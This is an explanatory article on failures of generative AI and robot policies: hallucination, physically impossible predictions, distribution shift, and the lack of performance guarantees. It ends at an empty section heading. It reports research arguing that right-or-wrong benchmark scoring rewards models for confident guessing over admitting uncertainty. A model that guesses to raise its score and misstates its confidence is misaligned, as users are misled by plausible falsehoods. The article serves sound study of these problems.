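# Failures of large generative models and robots: hallucination, physics errors and the lack of performance guarantees

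## Generative models, robot policies and what a guarantee would say

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns in data, such as text, video or recorded routes, and produces new samples that resemble the data. Chatbots and video generators are generative models, and a growing number of robots run on similar ones. These systems often perform well and then fail in ways their builders did not foresee. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong date in a fluent sentence, or a robot arm that has lifted a cup many times may miss it after someone moves a lamp. A performance guarantee is a justified statement that a system will meet a stated requirement, always or with a stated probability, under stated conditions. Such guarantees are hard to give for these systems, and much of the difficulty comes from how engineers make them.

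### Predicting the next token or frame

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term foundation model for a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Most of the training needs no human labelling, because the data already contain the right answers. For a language model, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the fitted numbers inside it, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t.

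To generate text, software draws one token from the model's predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values allow less probable ones. The training score rewards likely continuations, which can include false sentences.

Video generation works in much the same way, with frames in place of words. Some models cut images into patches and treat those as tokens. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. The prediction can depend on a text prompt, earlier frames or an action. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) uses the term world model for a model that predicts how the state of the world changes when an agent acts. Its examples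 include GAIA-1, which was trained on 4,700 hours of driving video and generates further driving video from any combination of video, actions and text.

A second meaning of "world model" is the picture of an environment that a system forms internally while training for something else. A language model trained only to predict tokens might contain a usable map of a city, or just a set of habits that usually gives the right answer. It is hard to tell which from its outputs alone. In both senses, a world model represents how an environment is laid out and how it changes, and that representation can be wrong.

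### From a camera image to a movement

A robot policy is the function that turns a robot's observations and instructions into movements. In a vision-language-action model, that function is built from a model of images and text. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, use the term only for systems that take in images and a natural-language instruction and directly generate control commands, which excludes language models that only choose among ready-made skills.

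Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, introduced the name "vision-language-action model". They took models that could already answer questions about pictures and treated robot control as another question to answer. The input is the current camera image and a line of text asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The output is a string of eight whole numbers. One signals whether the task is over, three give the displacement of the robot's hand along the three spatial axes, three give its rotation, and one gives the extension of the gripper. The designers divided the range of each quantity except the stop signal into 256 equal steps, so a value of 128 is near the middle. Software converts the numbers back into a command, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, runs one to three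 times a second on remote computers.

The training data mix web images and text with demonstrations that 13 robots collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. The model learns what objects look like and what words mean from the web material, so it can place a can on a named icon that appeared in no demonstration. It learns movements only from the demonstrations, and Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that its physical skills stay within the range of that data. They also block every output except valid action numbers whenever the model controls the robot. This guarantees that each command is well formed, but it doesn't guarantee where the arm will go.

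Many later models do not use action tokens. *ActionCache* (2026) describes the now prominent alternative, in which a separate component generates a short sequence of continuous movements, called a chunk, and refines the whole chunk over several steps, much as a diffusion model refines an image. Kawaharazuka and colleagues report that one such model, π0, can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. Companies also add a planner. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, pairs a vision-language-action model that can move a full humanoid with a separate reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes.

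### False statements, impossible predictions and wrong actions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Most people would now call this answer a hallucination, but the word originally had a narrower meaning. Researchers in machine translation used it for output unrelated to the source text. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, people increasingly used the word for false claims about the world.

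The same sentence can be a hallucination under one meaning and not under the other. Suppose the input states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher would count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would count it as correct. They propose making the standard of truth part of the definition. An evaluator must name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), specify which part of it the model has access to, and set a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false by that standard.

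In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead call an output a hallucination when it contradicts either the input or the model's training data, and they treat plain factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is wrong, since Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues would have to count it if the evaluator takes the present world as the reference. The distinction hardly matters to a user who relies on the answer, but it helps an engineer choose a fix. Training a model to decline when it lacks knowledge can stop it inventing a bookshop, but only newer information will correct the Olympics answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators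 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition also shapes what a benchmark measures, so it matters to anyone comparing scores. A broad working definition, which covers both older and newer usage, is a plausible output that is false or that contradicts the model's input.

Generative models can also get physical events wrong without producing any text. For example, a video model given a frame of a glass sliding off a table might generate frames in which the glass hangs in the air. An evaluator has to check the clip against the laws of motion, because no document contradicts it. Firoozi and colleagues also use the word "hallucination" for such physically infeasible outputs, and they describe how these errors can affect robots. Engineers sometimes use image generators to vary their training pictures, for instance by replacing the object in a robot's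 gripper, and a picture with an unrealistic grasp can make the resulting policy worse.

A robot can also do the wrong thing. For example, a robot told to put a can in a drawer might close its gripper beside the can, move to the drawer and open an empty hand. This could have several causes. Liu and colleagues distinguish a false belief about the surroundings from a bad plan based on correct beliefs, and both from disregard of the instruction. They illustrate the false belief with a web agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent's written reasoning reveals the mistake. When a policy outputs only numbers, an observer has no written reasoning to check and learns only that the can is still on the table. This is one reason robotics researchers mostly count completed tasks. A person can also read a chatbot's answer before acting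 on it, but a robot has already moved when it makes an error.

### Distribution shift and the meaning of a success rate

We can use the number of tasks a system completed in a test to predict its future performance only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use. The shift may be obvious, as when a robot trained in one kitchen is used in another, or as slight as a change in the light. In the Olympics question, the passage of time alone causes the shift.

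A robot's own actions are a further source of shift, which Firoozi and colleagues call more subtle. If a robot drifts a centimetre off course, its view may be one that its policy's demonstrations never included. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the following view even further from the demonstrations. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, because each output affects the next input. A model can therefore do well on a fixed set of recorded images and badly on a robot that acts on its predictions.

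The success rate is the share of trials in which a system completes the task. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its observed rate is 80 per cent, but its true rate, meaning the rate over an endless run of similar trials, could well differ. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed trials. By one standard method, the 95 per cent interval for this robot is about 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 successes in 200 trials, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

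The 95 per cent refers to the method, meaning that over many series of trials, about 95 in 100 of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. Firoozi and colleagues argue that safety-critical robotics usually needs this reading of probability, in which a bound on the chance of collision must also bound the observed rate of collisions. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption, do not automatically provide such a bound, because their results depend on that assumption. Neither kind of interval accounts for distribution shift, so twenty trials on a clean table do not show how a robot will perform on a cluttered one.

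### The parts of a guarantee

The maker of a household robot might promise that, in a particular kitchen with a particular set of twelve cups, the robot will put a cup on the shelf without breaking it in at least 90 per cent of attempts, and might state this with 95 per cent confidence based on a series of trials. This promise includes a requirement, a probability, a set of conditions and a kind of evidence. If any of these is missing, the customer cannot know what the maker has promised.

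Engineers call a precise requirement a specification. "Put the cup on the shelf without breaking it" is close to one, but "tidy the kitchen" is too vague. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes formal languages for writing specifications, including temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold or must eventually happen. It also lists unsolved problems, including requirements that conflict, such as those for speed, energy use and safety, and requirements that change while the robot is running. The choice of requirement matters because a robot that never moves is certain to satisfy "break no cups".

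In the promise about the cups, 90 per cent is the claimed success rate and 95 per cent is the confidence that the evidence supports the claim. A guarantee can also be for success every time, which is a probability of one. The promise applies only under its conditions. A thirteenth cup falls outside them, so breaking it would not make the promise false.

Evidence for a guarantee can come from trials, calibration data or proofs. Trials test the whole system, including flaws that nobody has thought of, but they cover only the conditions tried, and a finite number of trials always leaves some uncertainty about the system's true performance. Calibration data are examples from the intended setting with known answers, which engineers use to adjust how much doubt a system expresses. For example, a driving system might output the set "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of a single label. It is calibrated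 at 95 per cent if such sets contain the true label for 95 per cent of future inputs. This guarantee holds on average over inputs like those in the calibration data, so individual cases can still go wrong. A proof deduces from written assumptions that the system meets a requirement. It can cover infinitely many situations, but it applies to a physical machine only as far as the assumptions hold.

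### Written equations and fitted numbers

In conventional robotics, engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will work. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes classical control as starting from a mathematical model that predicts how a system behaves, after which the engineer designs a controller for the task. Take a single joint with inertia J, angle θ and target angle θ*. Newton's law for rotation gives J·θ″ = u, where u is the motor's torque and each prime marks a rate of change. The engineer chooses u = a(θ* − θ) − b·θ′, with a and b positive, which acts like a spring towards the target plus a brake. A line of calculus shows that the quantity ½J(θ′)² + ½a(θ* − θ)², a kind of energy, changes at the rate −b(θ′)², so it never grows and it falls whenever the joint is moving. The joint can stay at rest only at the target, because anywhere else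 the spring term would set it moving again. It therefore settles there from every starting position, which no number of trials could establish. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, so it would no longer apply if a gear slipped or the joint carried an unmodelled load.

A learned policy gives engineers nothing comparable to work from. One could in principle write it as a formula, but the formula would contain 35 million fitted numbers for RT-1 and 55 billion for the largest version of its successor, RT-2, and none of those numbers stands for a rule such as "slow down near glass". Bommasani and colleagues say that training induces the behaviour of foundation models in general, and that nobody constructs it explicitly. This is also why such models are attractive. Psiris and colleagues note that classical methods work well in structured, predictable surroundings but need reprogramming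 when the task changes, while learned methods cope better with disorder. A home is full of things, such as crumpled towels, for which nobody has a convenient equation. Engineers therefore turn to learned policies in the settings where the classical kind of proof is hardest to obtain.

Surveys of robotics treat the lack of assurance as an open problem. Firoozi and colleagues ask how anyone can vouch for foundation models in safety-critical robots. They explain that testing before deployment is difficult because the test scenarios may already be in the enormous training data, errors are hard to predict, and free-form output such as a written plan is hard to grade automatically. Three years later, Psiris and colleagues still list unforeseen failure modes, weak physical grounding and limited interpretability among the main challenges, along with slow computation and scarce data. *An Anatomy of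 Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) names safety, interpretability and reliable interaction together as one of five challenges for the field. Bommasani and colleagues had earlier warned that when many products adapt the same foundation model, they all inherit its defects.

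## Language models that state false facts

False statements probably have the best-developed explanation of any failure of generative models. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offered a mathematical account of where they come from and why later training does not remove them. The researchers first asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each invented a different title for his dissertation, and all three gave the wrong year.

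### Errors from error-free text

Engineers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text using the next-token method described above and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Kalai and colleagues analyse pretraining first and generously assume that every sentence in the training text is true.

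Even then, it isn't obvious that a model has to make errors. A program that always replied "I don't know" would state nothing false, and neither would one that only recited its training text. But pretraining rewards matching the probabilities of a whole body of language, including true sentences missing from the training sample, and both programs would do badly at that.

To show that a good base model does err, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of plausible sentences. Half are true sentences drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each sentence as valid or as an error. Any base model can do this job: software looks up the probability that the model gives to a sentence and labels the sentence valid if that probability exceeds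 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false sentences. The bound is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates a false sentence.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of plausible sentences that are valid, and |E| the number that are false.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the sentences to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The model generates one of them with a certain frequency, the source of the training text produces one with another, and δ is the difference between these two frequencies.

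The proof splits the sentences at the threshold. If a false sentence lies above it, the classifier wrongly accepts it, and the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The same sentence makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier wrongly rejects true sentences below the threshold. If these make up 30 per cent of the language that the model imitates, the model must place about 30 per cent of its own output below the threshold, give or take δ. Very little of this output can be true, because there are only |V| true sentences and each receives at most 1/|E|, so the rest consists of false sentences.

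If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier does no better than chance, so err_iiv is one half and the bound becomes 1 − 1/364 − δ. If δ is small, a base model that names a date for this person is wrong almost every time.

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. If a model generated its high-probability sentences too often or too rarely, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its training score, and a model whose training has settled has little room left for such a gain. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, which fits this argument. Post-training made the match worse. However, choosing among four options is a much narrower test than writing freely.

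### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what a sample has missed, such as the birthdays missing from a training text. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, Turing's estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this estimate to facts. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in fresh text of the same kind will concern birthdays missing from the training text. A base model that imitates such text will state these missing birthdays at about the same rate and get nearly all of them wrong, so it should err on at least 20 per cent of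 birthdays.

The later paper extends this floor to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, with sr at 20 per cent and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of about 18 per cent minus δ. With a million examples, the square-root term alone subtracts 12 points, so the guarantee is weak for small training sets. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to sr, so the floor could not be much higher. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not prevent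 these errors in a base model, because the model reproduces the phrase only as often as the text does.

The lower bound on hallucination applies to arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from rules. Kalai and Vempala use the example of a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts report something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated base model would invent about half of those it writes. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or, more surprisingly, to the titles of books and articles, few of which appear only once because authors and indexes repeat them. Language models are notorious for inventing references, and a group of lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research with invented court cases, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why pretraining should produce false references. They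 suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause and consider looking titles up in a database a sensible remedy.

Other errors occur when a model fits its task badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike any in it, and problems too hard to compute also cause errors, so real base models should do worse than the floor.

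### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues list several methods that have reduced hallucination. They blame the remaining hallucinations on how researchers score models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, is right once in 365 tries and averages 0.003 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but declines when unsure.

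Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with invented details. The researchers therefore doubt that another hallucination benchmark would help much, because a model that declined to answer more often would do better on that benchmark but worse on all the others.

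The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the link between scoring and behaviour is less certain because it assumes that developers tune their models towards these benchmarks. Companies advertise their scores prominently, so this is plausible. However, Kalai and colleagues do not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, so we don't know how much less models would guess if the rules changed.

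### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the benchmarks that people already use, and to state the new rule in every question. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

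p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At t = 0.9 it would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. Guessing a birthday at random loses almost a full point on average even at t = 0.5. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

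India's JEE entrance exam, the American SAT in earlier years and some hallucination benchmarks have used penalties of this kind, but few of those benchmarks give the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want it stated so that a model can adapt to it, which would allow a single model to be best at every threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to choose one level of caution for all purposes, and the model will score worse on a benchmark whose penalty suits a different level.

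The rule does not by itself make a model's confidence accurate. A model that is right only half the time when its estimate is 90 per cent will answer questions it should decline, and lose points. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activations, which offers some hope, but GPT-4's calibration got worse in post-training. An auditor could check a model's calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, a model with accurate confidence estimates should get no more than about one in ten of its attempted answers wrong.

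### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model and the truth as computable functions, meaning functions that some program can calculate. The truth function, f, assigns exactly one correct output to every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one input.

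The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models at all stages of training can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The function f, which gives the correct answers, is chosen so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from the answer of h₀, the correct answer to s₁ differs from the answer of h₁, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

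The logic is sound, but this f is defined by giving answers that the models did not give, so it need not resemble any subject people ask about. Xu and colleagues therefore add natural tasks that exceed the computing power of current models. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which is more than a trillion strings when n = 40. This limit is real, but it hardly explains ordinary factual errors, such as a chatbot getting a birthday wrong.

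We also can't infer from "infinitely often" how frequently users will see an error. In the second construction, the model at position k in the list is certain to fail only from the corresponding question onwards, and those questions may be strings so long that nobody would type them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the inevitability result but deny that it can explain language models' practical problems.

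Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the case and add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. If a model answered wrongly for only finitely many programs, an engineer could put the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues note that such questions come up in practice, as when programmers ask whether a loop will terminate.

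Their theorem allows the model only two outputs, "halts" and "does not halt". It doesn't cover a model that may also say "I don't know", a refusal that Mohsin and colleagues call a sign of incompleteness. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model hallucinates in some formal world as soon as it answers one question from outside its training data, but this means only that we can imagine a world in which the answer is false. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors in our world, though it would be wrong in an imaginary one where 3 + 8 is 12. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala, despite the title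 of their paper, had already warned readers not to take their result as proof of inevitability.

I find the weaker claim that survives all this more useful: no model can answer every question and never be wrong.

 A model can avoid errors by declining, and the price is correct answers that it would otherwise have given.

### What declining costs

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 90 per cent chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60 per cent chance on 30, and a 10 per cent chance on the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets 65 right and 35 wrong on average. If it answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, it declines 20 questions and gets 63 right and 17 wrong, which is 18 fewer errors and only 2 fewer correct answers. With a threshold of 0.75, it declines 50 and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The stricter threshold avoids 12 more errors but gives up 18 more correct answers.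 A doctor checking a dose would probably accept that loss, while someone trying to remember a film's title would not. A robot has a similar choice if it can ask a person for help when unsure.

A model can lose usefulness by leaving out valid answers as well as by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output.

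### How often leading models guess without web search

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, say it is meant to measure both factual recall and the ability to abstain when a model does not know the answer. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without web search. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it as much as a right answer raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. This is the same trade-off as a confidence target of t = 0.5.

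The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 80 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the model's answers are false. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent, which correspond to about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The lowest hallucination rate at the time was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

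Language models quickly became more accurate in 2026, but not always more cautious. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57 per cent, but its net score was 20, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. By September, Artificial Analysis reported a highest accuracy of 67 per cent and a highest net score of 44. In October, it launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68 per cent, with a net score of 46.

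These published figures are enough to work out roughly what happens to every 100 questions:

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | v1, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101.) Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59, and with a penalty of 1 point it trails by 46 to 54. With a penalty of 3 points (t = 0.75), the scores would be about 2 and 45, although either model might decline to answer more often if the instructions specified the heavier penalty.

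A model can also have a low hallucination rate without answering most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4 per cent, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, at 1 per cent, but Artificial Analysis did not list this very small model among the leaders for accuracy or net score.

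Memorised test questions do not seem to distort the results much. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates do not measure how often a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary conversation.

### Answers with web search or source documents

With web search, a model no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a system that consults outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. They add that search may do little to prevent errors in working out an answer, such as miscounting letters in DEEPSEEK.

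Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document the user has supplied, since software that can check the output against the document can discard the mistakes. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in this kind of hallucination for GPT-4 than in false claims made without a source. Some benchmarks now penalize such errors heavily. In a test of 120 private legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks each finished document against the source files, and a document with a single material hallucination loses all credit for the task, even if it meets every other criterion.

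## A model trained on Manhattan taxi rides and its map of the streets

Correct directions alone do not show whether a model has an accurate internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that only learns to predict the next turn of a taxi ride also learns the layout of the city. They used Manhattan, where they had the true map for comparison. If the model did learn the layout, a company could build a navigation tool from recorded directions without surveying the streets. The question also matters in science, where researchers train similar models on proteins and genes, and Vafa later tested one on planetary orbits.

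### From taxi rides to training text

New York's taxi regulator publishes where rides begin and end. Vafa and colleagues took about 3.4 million Manhattan rides from early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,580 intersections. Their map has 9,846 "streets", each a one-way link between neighbouring intersections, so a two-way block counts twice.

The records do not include the route between pickup and drop-off, so the researchers generated routes themselves, in three ways:

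- Shortest paths: software found the shortest route for each ride, which gave 2.9 million different routes.
- Noisy shortest paths: the researchers lengthened streets by random amounts to imitate traffic, found the shortest routes again, and repeated this for 50 sets of lengths. This gave 31 million routes.
- Random walks: software started at a random intersection and took random legal turns for up to 100 steps. This gave 91 million routes, most of them aimless.

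The researchers turned each route into a line of text containing the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as N, E and SW, and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. They used the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 but trained the networks from scratch, without any English text. The shortest-path model has 89 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

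All three models gave good directions. For pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

### Why a legal next turn proves little

Earlier researchers had tested such models in two ways. They counted how often the model's top prediction for the next move was legal, and they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current position from the model's internal activations. All three taxi models score almost 100 per cent on the first test. In the second, probes identified the right intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

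Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect-4 to show why legal moves are weak evidence. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and a move is legal if its column still has space. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move from more than 99 per cent of positions, so it would almost pass the next-move test.

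The test fails because different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose column 3 has room for 10 more disks on one board and 20 on another. Dropping ten disks into column 3 is legal on both boards, but an eleventh is legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, covers any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Once states that behave identically have been merged, for any two that remain, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A good test therefore has to use sequences long enough to reach that difference.

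### The compression and distinction tests

In the taxi experiment, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The compression test starts with two different routes that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model generates after one route, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1 per cent. They then check the probability of each turn after the other route, and the pair fails if any turn falls below the cutoff. Compression precision is essentially the share of pairs that pass.

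The distinction test takes two different states and uses the true map to find the shortest sequences of turns that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Distinction recall is the share of these sequences that the model also accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. Distinction precision is the share of the differences between the states in the model's predictions that also exist on the true map.

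| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model with a perfect map would score 1.00 throughout. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but it fails half the compression trials. Its compression score is 100 per cent when the researchers compare only the next turn after the two routes, so the inconsistencies appear in later turns.

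The figure of one half depends on the 1 per cent cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01 per cent, the random-walk model's compression precision rises to 0.79, while its distinction scores stay at 1.00 and 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.0001 per cent, compression precision reaches 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 because many illegal turns now have a probability above the cutoff. No cutoff that Vafa and colleagues tried gives perfect scores on all three measures, but a lower cutoff can give the random-walk model considerably better results than those in the main table.

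The same type of network can pass both tests. The researchers applied them to two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model's compression precision was 0.00, and the synthetic model's was 0.98. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games show only a narrow part of what the rules allow, much as shortest paths show only some of the ways to drive through a city.

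### Redrawing the map from the model's routes

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each model's output. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations. Software then placed the intersections at their true locations and followed the routes turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, the software drew that street. If not, it drew a false street to the nearby intersection that let the rest of the route continue longest. It also limited the length of streets and the number of exits from each intersection. The method favours the models, because it adds a false street only when a route cannot be explained without one.

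The resulting maps hardly resemble Manhattan. Even in the random-walk model's map, some streets pass over others, and some have impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that heads east.

A model with a perfect map might still produce false streets if it sometimes output a wrong turn. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed a turn at random in 20 per cent of them, because about 20 per cent of the random-walk model's routes were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes. This rules out random slips as the explanation, but the model could still have a good map and sometimes confuse one intersection with another, since those errors would not be random.

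### Forced detours

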